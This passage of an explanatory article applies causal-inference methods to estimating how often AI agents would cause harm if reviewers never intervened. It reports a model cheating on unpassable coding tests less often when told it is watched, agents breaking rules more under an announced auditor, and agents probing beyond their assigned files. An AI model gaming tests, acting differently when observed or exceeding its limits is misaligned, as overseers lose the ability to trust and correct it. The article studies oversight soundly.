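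Measuring patients at random did not remove the bias. The bias disappeared from the weighted estimates only when measurement did not affect treatment, which is impossible for an agent whose reviewers must read a run before they can stop it.

With this remedy, the g-formula also needs an equation for when staff measure, in addition to the equations for what they find. When measurement was random, the g-formula with N was still off by as much as 2.9 points, which Pirondini and colleagues attribute to an overcomplicated equation for measurement. Weighting avoided that error but was less precise. For patients who were never ventilated, its standard error was 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the g-formula.

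### Combining the two models

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation uses both a model of harm and a model of who gets treated. Like the backward version of the g-formula, it starts by predicting the outcome from the history at the last decision. It then corrects those predictions using the inverse probability weights, and repeats both steps for each earlier decision.

The same 10,000 coding tasks can illustrate one such correction, if reviewers read all of them at the second look. They left 5,400 calm tasks and 800 warned ones alone, and the correct weights are 1.11 for the calm tasks and 5 for the warned ones. Suppose the analyst's model of harm ignores the warning and predicts an incident rate of 3.45% for every task. That makes 345 predicted incidents in the weighted data, which actually contain 860. The method raises all the predictions until the totals match, and the estimate becomes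 8.6%.

Now suppose the model of harm is right, predicting 20% for warned tasks and 1% for calm ones, but the analyst wrongly gives every task a weight of 1. The untouched tasks have 214 predicted incidents and 214 recorded ones, so the estimate stays at the average prediction over all 10,000 tasks, which is again 8.6%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 3.45%.

This property, called double robustness, means that with enough data the estimate is right if either model is right. In another simulation by Pirondini and colleagues, measurement had no influence on ventilation, so leaving out N made the model of death wrong but not the model of treatment. The g-formula estimate of survival under constant ventilation was then off by 3.3 points, and the targeted maximum likelihood estimate by only 0.2. In the main simulation, leaving out N made both models wrong, and the targeted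 maximum likelihood estimate was off by 2.0 points.

Double robustness protects against a badly chosen equation, but it can't make up for missing information or a failure of positivity. When the coding agent's reviewers acted on unlogged danger signs, targeted maximum likelihood would give the same wrong estimate as the other two methods, 8.6% instead of 15.0%.

### Early or delayed ventilation in London

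Pirondini and colleagues then applied all three methods to intensive care records from University College London Hospitals for January 2020 to July 2023. Invasive ventilation means sedating a patient, putting a tube into their windpipe and using a machine to breathe for them. It has its own risks, but a patient who waits may be sicker by the time it starts.

From 8,676 intensive care stays, 827 patients met the entry criteria, and 18.7% of them died within 30 days. The early strategy starts ventilation within 24 hours and continues it for at least three days. The delayed strategy allows no ventilation for three days, then starts it by day 10 if the patient is still alive and in intensive care. Under both strategies, once a patient has been ventilated for three days, doctors decide when to stop. Each patient's history included measurements such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, each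 with a variable for whether staff had taken it that day.

Of the patients who started ventilation in the first three days, 28.9% died, compared with 43.1% of those who started between days 4 and 12. These raw figures are a poor measure of the danger of waiting, because the second group consists of patients who got worse and leaves out everyone who waited and recovered without a ventilator. The adjusted estimates of 30-day mortality, with 95% intervals, give less clear evidence that waiting is dangerous.

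| Method | Early | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 19.9% (6.9–51.2) | 18.6% (8.3–45.1) |
| g-formula | 17.9% (12.1–25.5) | 13.4% (10.4–17.3) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 20.8% (18.8–22.8) | 24.3% (20.7–28.0) |

Pirondini and colleagues conclude that the timing makes little difference, but a more cautious reading is that these data can't settle the question. The g-formula favours waiting by 4.5 points, while targeted maximum likelihood favours starting early by 3.5. The g-formula's interval for delayed ventilation excludes the targeted maximum likelihood estimate. All three analyses used the same patients and the same list of confounders, so the gap comes from the modelling. A company that ran only one method on its agent's log would not see this disagreement.

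### Rules for looking as well as intervening

The analyses so far change only the treatment and leave the measurement schedule as it was. A company may want to change both, for instance by reading each run half as often and stopping it at the first warning. The two choices interact. Neugebauer, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of the Joint Effect of a Dynamic Treatment Intervention*, note that two perfect trials of the same treatment rule could reach different, equally valid conclusions if one tested patients more often than the other.

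An analyst can treat each look as a second kind of intervention and weight for both, but positivity is then very hard to satisfy. Estimating the effect of testing every six months requires patients whose doctors tested them every six months and at no other time. Kreif and colleagues tried this with the records of 51,179 people with diabetes, combining four blood-sugar thresholds for stronger treatment with four testing schedules. After a year and a half, at most a few patients were still following any of the 16 combinations.

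The "no direct effect" assumption makes more of the data usable. Neugebauer and colleagues credit it to a 2008 paper by Robins, Orellana and Rotnitzky. It holds that looking changes nothing unless somebody acts on what they see. In symbols, for any sequence of interventions ā and looks n̄,

L\*(ā, n̄) = L\*(ā) and Y(ā, n̄) = Y(ā).

A patient with an extra test in month three can then count as following the six-month schedule, as long as the doctor treated the patient as if that test hadn't happened. That condition is a weakness, because few doctors would ignore an alarming result. Kreif and colleagues got much narrower intervals this way, but relatively more very large weights under the less frequent schedules.

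The simpler remedy, adding N to the history, doesn't need this assumption. Díaz (2026), in *Longitudinal causal inference under informative missingness using the self-censoring model*, gives a reason to avoid joint rules where possible. Patients may also receive other treatments at a clinic visit, so a rule that forces more visits changes more than the information available. Reviewers who open a run may likewise answer the agent's questions or fix its permissions.

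Kreif and colleagues checked the assumption that testing has no direct effect on patients. Everyone in their study started with blood sugar above the lowest threshold, so under the rule using that threshold, everyone got the stronger treatment from the first day, whatever later tests showed. If the assumption holds, the testing schedule should not affect the risk of kidney damage under this rule. The estimated risk rose as tests became rarer, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and unrecorded differences between the patients could also explain them.

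### Agents that know somebody is watching

For AI agents there is stronger evidence against the assumption, because researchers can control when an agent is watched. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. It cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. When the prompt added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on 8 of the same tasks. It cheated on 6 when the prompt promised a human reviewer or said only "This session is recorded." Nobody intervened in any of these runs. If a company collected its logs under such a notice and then removed both the notice and the reviewers, this model's cheating on tasks like these might roughly triple.

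Watching agents can also change how often they show warning signs. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) forbade 420 teams of agents to discuss their tasks and told half the teams that a human auditor was reading their chat. Forbidden posts doubled in the teams told about the auditor. A reviewer who treated such posts as a warning sign would have intervened more often because of the announcement.

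These agents were told they were being watched, but some models work out for themselves that they are being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which suppressing this awareness increased misbehaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that awareness can also make a model behave worse, because it may believe that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

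Silent looks are safer to analyse than announced ones. If the agent can't tell which runs reviewers read, and doesn't have to wait while they read, reading a run can't change it. A general notice that runs may be read may still affect every run, so the estimates apply only while the notice stays in place.

Under those conditions, unread runs can fill the worst gap in the log. When the coding agent's reviewers intervened in every warned task, the harm rate without intervention could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. Had they skipped the second look in a random half of the tasks, the skipped tasks with an uncorrected plan would have given that rate directly, 8.6%. If reviewers read suspicious tasks first, the unread ones are safer than average, so the analyst has to weight each one by the inverse of its probability of going unread. This works only if some of the most suspicious tasks go unread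 and the company learns of harm in unread tasks as reliably as in flagged ones.

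## Hospital risk alerts: when reviewers' trust changes over time

In the coding example, reviewers intervened in 80% of warned tasks throughout. People who work with automated alerts are rarely this consistent, because each good or bad experience changes how much they trust the alerts and how often they ignore them.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) reads hospital patients' electronic records and warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it flags a patient who is heading for septic shock, and a doctor prevents the shock by ordering antibiotics early. The record now contains an alert with no shock after it, which looks like a false alarm. Better responses from clinicians therefore make the alerts appear less accurate.

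Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) call this problem "confounding medical interventions" in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Several of them worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which evaluates such software. A follow-up paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), renamed it "interfering medical interventions", because a prediction doesn't strictly confound the link between treatment and outcome. When staff treat mostly the patients with high predicted risk, the raw record makes high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are and low-risk predictions look more accurate.

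The problem now affects a product on the market. Bayesian Health's TREWS has FDA clearance, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026). In the validation study of 7,732 hospital visits, 11.7% of flags were correct, according to the application material reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics (2026). Once clinicians act on the flags, that figure could fall further even if the software doesn't change. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists no authorised plan for future changes to the device, so the software may stay much the same while clinicians' trust in it changes.

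### Reviewers who relax as the agent improves

Feng and colleagues note that clinicians' willingness to engage with a TREWS alert depended on their earlier experience with the system. Trust can also be very low. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a different product, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023.

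A variation on the coding agent's log illustrates how changing trust affects an estimate. We split the 10,000 tasks in which nobody corrected the plan into an early half and a late half, and assume the company improves the agent between them. When nobody intervenes, warned tasks end in an incident 30% of the time in the early half and 10% in the late half. Reviewers notice the improvement and trust the agent more, so they intervene in 95% of warned tasks in the early half but only 65% in the late half. Nothing changes in calm tasks.

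| | Early half | Late half |
|---|---|---|
| Warned tasks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Warned tasks left alone | 100 | 700 |
| Incidents in those tasks | 30 | 70 |
| Incident rate, all tasks left alone | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| True never-intervene rate | 12.6% | 4.6% |

The agent has become much safer, but the incident rate among tasks without intervention has risen because reviewers now let more of the risky tasks proceed. For the same reason, observing only untreated patients biases any overall measure of performance.

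Weighting can go wrong here too. Over the whole period, the true never-intervene rate is still 8.6%, and reviewers still left 20% of warned tasks alone. An analyst who doesn't know that reviewers' habits changed will give those 800 tasks the same weight and get 5.6%. Weighting the two halves separately (by 20 and about 2.9 at the second look) recovers 8.6%, but 100 early tasks then account for half of the weighted warned tasks and three-quarters of the weighted incidents among them.

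In practice, trust doesn't change for everyone on one known date. Feng and colleagues doubt that hospitals can estimate the weights, because it is hard to anticipate how trust will change. They argue that even with exact weights, an alarm built on them would go off too often if some patients were almost certain to get treatment, because the weights would then become extreme. In their 2023 paper, they add that after deployment, a hospital would first have to spend time learning how its staff respond to the predictions.

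These objections are strongest for an alarm that has to work in real time. A company that wants one estimate from last year's log can let the reviewer model vary with the date, the reviewer and that reviewer's recent experience. But it still needs enough risky tasks that reviewers left alone when trust was lowest.

### Comparing like with like over time

Feng and colleagues propose tracking the risk among untreated patients with the same prediction instead of the overall rate. In the table, the incident rate among warned tasks that reviewers left alone fell from 30% to 10%. That fall is real, and it would have been the same if reviewers had left half of the warned tasks alone in both periods.

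The comparison is valid under either of two conditions. One is exchangeability given the predicted risk *q*:

Y(0) ⊥ A | *q*,

where A is the treatment decision and Y(0) is the outcome without treatment. If staff also react to other recorded facts, the analyst holds those fixed as well.

The other condition allows unrecorded reasons for treatment, provided the bias they cause stays constant:

P(Y(0) = 1 | *q*) − P(Y(0) = 1 | *q*, A = 0) = h(*q*) at every date.

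Suppose reviewers are good at spotting danger, so the warned tasks they leave alone have a 10% incident rate, while the rate for all warned tasks would be 20% if no one intervened. The gap h is 10 points. If h stays the same and the rate in the untouched tasks later rises to 15%, the no-intervention rate for all warned tasks must have risen to 25%. The analyst correctly sees a rise of 5 points without knowing either the 20% or the 25%.

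The gap between estimated and true risk can change even when reviewers behave consistently. If the tasks they leave alone always carry half the average risk, a rise in average risk from 20% to 30% will look like a rise from 10% to 15%, and the analyst will miss half the increase. Feng and colleagues derive a constant gap only under fairly special conditions, including that the change in risk doesn't depend on the unrecorded factor.

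### An alarm that adds up surprises

To detect a change quickly, they use a cumulative sum, a tool from factory quality control. In a simplified version for the coding agent, untouched warned tasks are supposed to have a 20% incident rate. Each of these tasks adds 0.8 to a running total if it ends in an incident and subtracts 0.2 if it doesn't. The total stays near zero while the rate is 20%. If the rate rises to 30%, the total grows by 0.1 per task on average, or 10 after 100 tasks, when chance alone would typically move it by about 4.

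Nobody knows in advance when a change will start, so the program calculates the total from every possible starting date and keeps the most extreme total. It also simulates many records in which the risk never changed, and sets the alarm limit so that only a chosen share of them ever cross it.

Careful reviewers delay the alarm. If they step into 80% of warned tasks, the agent has to produce 500 warned tasks before 100 go untouched. At 95%, the number is 2,000. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, overly trusting clinicians treated nearly every patient whose predicted risk was above 50%. When the true risk rose most among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later with these clinicians than with less trusting ones. Trust made little difference when the risk of low-risk patients changed just as much.

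They also simulated clinicians who started to rely on an unrecorded factor just when the predictions went wrong. The alarm's chance of detecting the change (its power) dropped by 30%. They consider this coincidence unlikely in a hospital, because clinicians would have to know exactly when performance decayed. It seems more plausible for AI agents, since reviewers usually hear when a new version goes live and may well start watching it differently then.

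The real-data demonstration used past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A model trained on data up to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The running total started to climb in May 2020, and the alarm went off late that year.

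The pandemic could explain the alarm in several ways. Different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. But the anaesthetists had also changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, which may have changed who went untreated. The alarm alone doesn't show whether the risk really changed or exchangeability failed, so somebody has to investigate.

A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients, set off no alarm, but this is limited evidence because monitoring of that version started only in October 2020. Feng and colleagues kept the patients used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring, since outcomes already used to retrain a model can't fairly test its predictions. A company that patches its agent after each incident would need a similar separation.

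Their 2023 paper compares six monitoring procedures on simulated patients who might return to hospital after discharge. Ignoring the interventions was sometimes the fastest way to detect a change and sometimes among the slowest. Of the procedures that allowed for the interventions, the most powerful tested for overconfident predictions within groups of patients and used no weights. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection when the change affected treated patients, but slowed it when the change affected untreated patients, because random assignment left fewer of them untreated.

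These results don't give a never-intervene rate. Under exchangeability and positivity, an analyst could estimate that rate by averaging the untreated risks over all predictions, which is the g-formula for a single decision. If the analyst can assume only a constant gap, every term in that average would be wrong by an unknown amount. The method also treats each patient as one decision, whereas an agent's task may involve many. A company could probably best use it to detect when an existing estimate of the never-intervene rate has gone out of date.

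### One task changes how reviewers treat the next

Suppose a reviewer lets a warned task through and the agent deletes a customer's data. For the next month, that reviewer stops every warned task. Statisticians speak of interference when what is done in one case affects another, and it breaks the usual assumption that tasks are independent. (A reviewer's vigilance can also fall within a single session, as it did among people approving the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.)

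Interference through the reviewer is a limited problem for the never-intervene rate. If nobody ever intervenes, a reviewer's mood can't affect the harm, so each task still has a well-defined outcome. But the history has to include the reviewer's recent experience if that experience also predicts harm, for example when a faulty new version of the agent has caused a bad week. Tasks reviewed after the same scare also belong in one cluster when the analyst calculates the sampling error.

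The damage is greater when a company wants to know the incident rate under a different arrangement in which reviewers still use their judgement. That rate depends on the whole stream of tasks. For example, a noisier warning system may lead reviewers to ignore important warnings.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, account for clinicians' trust when analysing hospital trials. In their model, a patient's outcome depends on the patient's condition, the alert, and how well the alert system performs overall, because clinicians respond differently to a system they trust. A false alarm about one patient can therefore harm another by reducing clinicians' trust in the system. Their trials assign whole groups of users, such as hospitals, to one system or another. For an agent, the equivalent would be to randomise teams of reviewers who don't share tasks.

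Chen and Oberst also ask what such a trial can show about a system it didn't test. Suppose a trial flagged tasks with a risk score above 70, and the company now wants to flag everything above 50. No reviewer in the trial saw a flag on a task that scored between 50 and 70. If those are 10% of all tasks, the range of possible values for the new incident rate is at least 10 percentage points wide. Chen and Oberst therefore advise testing several systems at once, with different outputs and accuracy.

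Their narrower ranges depend partly on the assumption that people who get no alert behave as if there were no system. But an agent's reviewers may be less careful when no warning appears. Researchers can check this in a trial by comparing unflagged tasks with similar tasks in a control group that has no warning system. The control group still has reviewers, so its incident rate isn't the rate we would see if no one ever intervened.

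### Thresholds and repeated predictions

Some companies may prefer an automatic rule that pauses the agent whenever a task's risk score crosses a threshold. Tasks just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of a pause. The design is harder to analyse when the company keeps changing the score or the threshold in response to earlier tasks.

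In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) handle this by calculating the score each patient would have received under every earlier version of the rule. They then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar. In one simulation, the threshold for referral to a heart-disease programme rose from 10% to about 18% as the clinic aimed to refer 30% of patients. Referral raised attendance by 24.7 percentage points, and the method estimated 24.0.

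For an agent, this would measure the effect of a pause on tasks near the threshold. But the never-intervene rate depends heavily on tasks far above the threshold, where every task gets a pause and positivity therefore fails. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues also assume that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment, which leaves out the effects of trust that Chen and Oberst model.

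Another error can occur when someone recalculates a risk score after an intervention. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 on medication. A model that subtracts the drug's full benefit and also uses the new, lower reading counts part of that benefit twice. Using the reading from before treatment avoids this. In the records of 4 million people in the UK, this method removed the inconsistency between visits without making the model worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients.

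A live risk score for an agent could make the same mistake by lowering the estimated risk twice, once for a reviewer's correction and again for the warning sign that the correction removed. Carrying the old value forward is harder to justify for an agent, because it assumes that the reading would have stayed the same without intervention, and an agent's situation can change completely within a few steps.

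Sperrin and colleagues also offer a version that handles many kinds of intervention through their effects on recorded risk factors. It assumes that two interventions that change a risk factor equally prevent the same amount of harm through that change, and the analyst has to add any other effects separately. In the coding example with hidden misreadings, correcting the agent's misreading of the request would remove the warning, and so would merely stopping its stray edits, but only the first would prevent the incident.

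## Two hundred AI agents followed as a cohort

Hospital records rarely show what would have happened without treatment, but researchers can let a group of AI agents work uninterrupted and record the results. Shu Jiang and Graham Colditz of Washington University in St. Louis did this in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, published in November 2026. They modelled the study on the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 women for years to see, for example, whether smokers had more strokes.

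The 200 agents ran on nine language models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, with a notebook that carried over from one task to the next. Jiang and Colditz measured time in completed tasks, because a fast model does more work in an hour than a slow one. Within each task, they measured time by the number of commands.

The researchers didn't assign any behaviour. The instructions listed the files each task needed, and opening any other file in the task folder counted as "curiosity". The outcome was "probing", which means going outside the assignment, for example by listing files elsewhere on the machine or trying something the environment blocks. A task's time at risk ran from its first command to its first act of probing, or to the end of the task if there was none.

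Agents opened unneeded files in 834 of the 3,600 tasks (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). Once an agent had opened an unneeded file, its odds of probing later in the same task were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never opened one (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). If opening unneeded files causes probing, preventing agents from opening them would avoid about 25% of the probing (5% to 38%).

Because no reviewer intervened and no agent left the study early, the 18% is a never-intervene rate without the g-formula or weights. But it measures how often agents probed in a test environment, and probing may harm nobody.

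The odds ratio is much less certain. The regression adjusts for the model, the task and the command number, but a misread task or notes from earlier tasks could lead an agent both to open extra files and to leave the folder. If we treat the odds ratio as a risk ratio, which is reasonable if few single commands are probes, its E-value is 3.3. The E-value for the lower end of the interval is only 1.4, so a fairly weak unrecorded cause could make the result compatible with no effect. All the probing came from 72 agents, which averaged about nine such tasks each. Jiang and Colditz allow for this by clustering the standard errors by agent.

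Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19%. This is weak evidence against a causal link. If the 25% figure is right, a fall of that size would lower probing by only about 2.5 percentage points. The later tasks also differed from the first six.

A second cohort of 106 agents did 20 tasks each and gave a wrong or missing answer in 30% of them. Agents that had checked their data more often in earlier tasks were less likely to fail the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) per standard deviation of checking. When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Adjusting for model and task therefore leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

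### When a reviewer can stop the task

If reviewers could have stopped these agents, they would probably not have done so at random. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web agent on 400 tasks. Some stopped the agent in advance to avoid mistakes, especially in tasks they had already needed to repeat because of errors. One group of users tended to step in late and keep control. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), users ended the agent's work when they expected it to fail whatever they did, or when they weren't sure how to intervene.

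When reviewers stop a task, they remove the rest of its time at risk, and they tend to stop the tasks in which an incident is most likely during that time. In an invented example, we follow 1,000 tasks, each until its first incident, a stop or the end. Of these, 40 have an incident in their first half. Reviewers then look at the other 960 and stop 200, mostly ones in which the agent has opened a file it didn't need.

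| Opened an unneeded file | Tasks at halfway | Stopped | Left running | Incidents in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 120 | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| No | 800 | 80 | 720 | 36 (5%) |

The as-reviewed rate is 88 incidents in 1,000 tasks, or 8.8%. If the stopped tasks would have had the same incident rates as the similar tasks left running, the never-intervene rate is

(40 + 160 × 30% + 800 × 5%) / 1,000 = 12.8%.

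Dividing by commands instead of tasks doesn't remove the gap, because the commands that stopped tasks lose are riskier than average.

### Censoring or competing event

Statisticians can treat a stop as a competing event or as censoring. A competing event makes the event of interest impossible, as a fatal heart attack rules out a later death from cancer. Censoring hides what happens next. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) shows that the choice depends on the question. An event is censoring if the analyst wants to know about the later outcomes it hides.

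A stop is a competing event when estimating the as-reviewed rate. The stopped task stays in the denominator and counts as having no incident after the stop, because none occurred. The same stop is treated as censoring when estimating the never-intervene rate, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how much the choice matters, using records of 2,045 dialysis patients, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. The table gives their estimates for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, next to the same quantities for our 1,000 tasks.

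| What counts | Kidney patient, within 10 years | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Death or incident, if nobody ever got a transplant or a stop | 59–62% | 12.8% |
| Death or incident, under actual practice | 43% | 8.8% |
| Death or incident before any transplant or stop | 34% | 8.8% |
| Death, incident, transplant or stop | 95% | 28.8% |

The 43% includes patients who died after a transplant. Our two middle figures are equal because an agent can't cause an incident once its task is stopped. They would differ if reviewers corrected the agent and let it continue, since it could still cause harm afterwards.

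For the agent, the top row is the rate of harm if reviewers never intervened. The other three rows describe current practice and become wrong if practice changes. According to van Geloven and colleagues, five of 16 published models of death on dialysis treated a transplant as censoring, and none explained what that meant for the predicted risk.

Treating stops as competing events can also make a bad review rule look good. Young and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease, which would reduce deaths from prostate cancer to zero. Similarly, if reviewers stop every task at its first command, there will be no incidents, but no task will be finished. The as-reviewed rate should therefore be reported with the share of tasks that reviewers stopped.

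Treating a stop as censoring also raises the question of whether a world without stops makes sense. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* points out that imagining a world without competing events is often impossible or uninformative. Nobody can prevent all deaths from other causes, but a company can easily tell its reviewers not to stop anything. The never-intervene rate is therefore better defined than many of its medical equivalents.

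*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) stopped observing every run by step 20. That limit needs no special treatment because it doesn't depend on how the run is going, so it doesn't bias the risk over the first 20 steps. A user closing the session is harder to handle. If harm could still occur after the closure but nobody would record it, the closure is censoring for the as-reviewed rate too.

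Stopping an agent may not end the risk. An agent stopped partway through moving a database can leave it unusable, and a faulty edit made before the stop may cause damage days later. The company therefore has to keep watching for harm from stopped tasks rather than assume they cause no later incidents.

### Weights for the tasks still running

If the analyst simply drops each task from the calculation when it stops, the second-half incident rate is 48 out of 760, or 6.3%. Combined with the 4% in the first half, this gives a risk of

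1 − 0.96 × 0.937 = 10.1%.

That is closer to 12.8% than the as-reviewed rate, but it assumes that the stopped tasks were no more dangerous than the rest.

Censoring weights correct this in the same way as the treatment weights in the zidovudine study. In *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, each participant still under observation gets a weight of one divided by the estimated chance of having stayed uncensored so far. For an agent, this chance is the estimated probability that the task has not yet been stopped, so the weight grows each time the task could have been stopped but wasn't.

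In our example, reviewers let a quarter of the tasks with an unneeded file continue, so each of those that continued gets a weight of 4. The other tasks had a 90% chance of continuing, so those that continued get a weight of 1.11. After weighting, the second half has 88 incidents in 960 tasks, or 9.2%, and the risk over both halves is 1 − 0.96 × 0.908 = 12.8%.

The weights help only because they differ from agent to agent. *Informative Censoring* gives the example of 100 COVID-19 patients, of whom 80 leave hospital alive within 30 days. Each of the 20 who remain gets a weight of 5, which restores the group to 100. But equal weights can't change the death rate among those 20, who are probably sicker than the people sent home, so the weights have to reflect each patient's condition. The bias in hospitals runs in the opposite direction from the bias with agents, because patients leave when they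 recover, whereas reviewers tend to stop agents that are getting into trouble.

If a reviewer stops an agent in its fifth task, what the agent writes in its notebook may affect how it behaves in the sixth. An analyst who wants to know how an agent would behave over 18 tasks without any intervention can't treat the sixth task as unaffected, even if nobody intervened in it, so the agent has to leave the analysis at its first stop. If each task has a 10% chance of a stop, only 15% of agents complete all 18 tasks without one. Wiping the notebook before each task would avoid this problem, but would change the agent that the company wants to know about.

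### Sorting tasks by something that happened later

Another mistake can make a useless intervention look effective even when reviewers choose tasks at random. Suppose reviewers in our example no longer stop anything. At the halfway point, 960 tasks haven't had an incident, and reviewers send a reminder in 480 of them, chosen at random. The reminder has no effect, and each group of 480 has 44 incidents in the second half.

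Sorting all 1,000 tasks by whether they ever got a reminder puts all 40 early incidents in the group without one, because a task had to get through its first half safely to receive a reminder. Epidemiologists call that safe first half immortal time. The incident rate is then 9.2% with a reminder (44 of 480) and 16.2% without (84 of 520), which makes the reminder seem to prevent more than 40% of incidents.

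The error is common in medicine. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis in which a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer appeared to cut the hazard of death by 44%. When the researchers set up the same comparison the way a trial would, the estimated hazard was 12% higher with the treatment, though the interval was also consistent with no effect.

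Leaving out the immortal time isn't enough, as Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) explain in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*. If we start the clock at the reminder for reminded tasks and at the first command for the others, the reminded group has 9.2 incidents per 100 half-tasks and the other has 8.4. The useless reminder now looks slightly harmful because the second half of a task is riskier than the first.

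The correct comparison counts every task as unreminded until its reminder arrives, and compares tasks at the same depth. In the second half, this gives 44 of 480 in each group. Jiang and Colditz do the equivalent by counting curiosity only from when an agent opens the file and adjusting for the command number. With real reviewers, the analyst would still have to account for the warning signs that prompted each reminder.

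When an agent has just opened an unneeded file, the record of its task is compatible with both the review rule "stop within five commands" and the rule "never stop". Hansford and colleagues describe a method for such cases. The analyst makes a copy of the record for each rule, drops a copy when the reviewer departs from that copy's rule, and uses censoring weights to make up for the dropped copies.

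### More than one incident in a task

Jiang and Colditz stop counting at the first act of probing, so ten acts in one task count the same as one. A company that has to restore every deleted folder will care about the total. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2023) gives a weighted formula that counts every incident. The analyst multiplies each incident by its task's weight at that moment, adds up the results, and divides by the number of tasks started. The model of stops must then include earlier incidents, since a reviewer who has just seen one is more likely to end the task.

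The number of incidents per task depends on how long tasks run. In a large trial that Janvin and colleagues discuss, intensive blood pressure treatment led to more episodes of acute kidney injury but fewer deaths. Some of the extra episodes may have occurred only because patients lived longer. Similarly, an agent may cause more incidents per task after its reviewers start letting tasks run longer, even if it is no more dangerous at any given step.

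One solution seems to be dividing by the amount of work done, which can be done in two ways. Suppose two tasks each have one incident, but one stops after 10 commands and the other runs for 90. Pooling them gives 2 incidents per 100 commands, while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 5.6 per 100. Fang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials*, recommend pooling when the aim is to measure the burden on a whole population. Companies usually want to know this burden.

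Neither version makes review rules comparable if risk changes during a task. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (2026) notes that the comparison is fair only when the underlying rate is constant. In our example, stopping a random half of the tasks halfway through would lower the rate from 6.5 to 5.7 incidents per 100 half-tasks without any change in the agent.

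A company can check whether risk rises as a task goes on by running the same tasks many times, but it should compare runs from different batches. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), runs launched together may succeed or fail together because they share infrastructure, which can make the risk appear to rise during a task when it doesn't.

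## Claude Code: comparing manual approval with automatic review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. Its permission mode determines what it may do without asking. In manual mode, it stops before most commands and edits, and the user approves or rejects each one. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, checks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's published figures for serious harm in the two modes differ by a factor of more than two, but it is harder to tell whether automatic review caused the difference.

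### How people and the classifier review the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people review differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

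Whether a user intervenes therefore depends on the user's past and on what the agent has just done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An analyst should distinguish these reasons, because the need for a correction may be a warning sign, while a user who finishes early probably isn't reacting to danger. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025 as the agent got better at hard tasks, much as clinicians' trust in an alert changes with its track record.

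Permission prompts seem to get little attention. Users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many commands never produce a prompt, even in manual mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. "Manual approval" can therefore mean anything from reading every command to reading very few, which makes the consistency assumption hard to satisfy.

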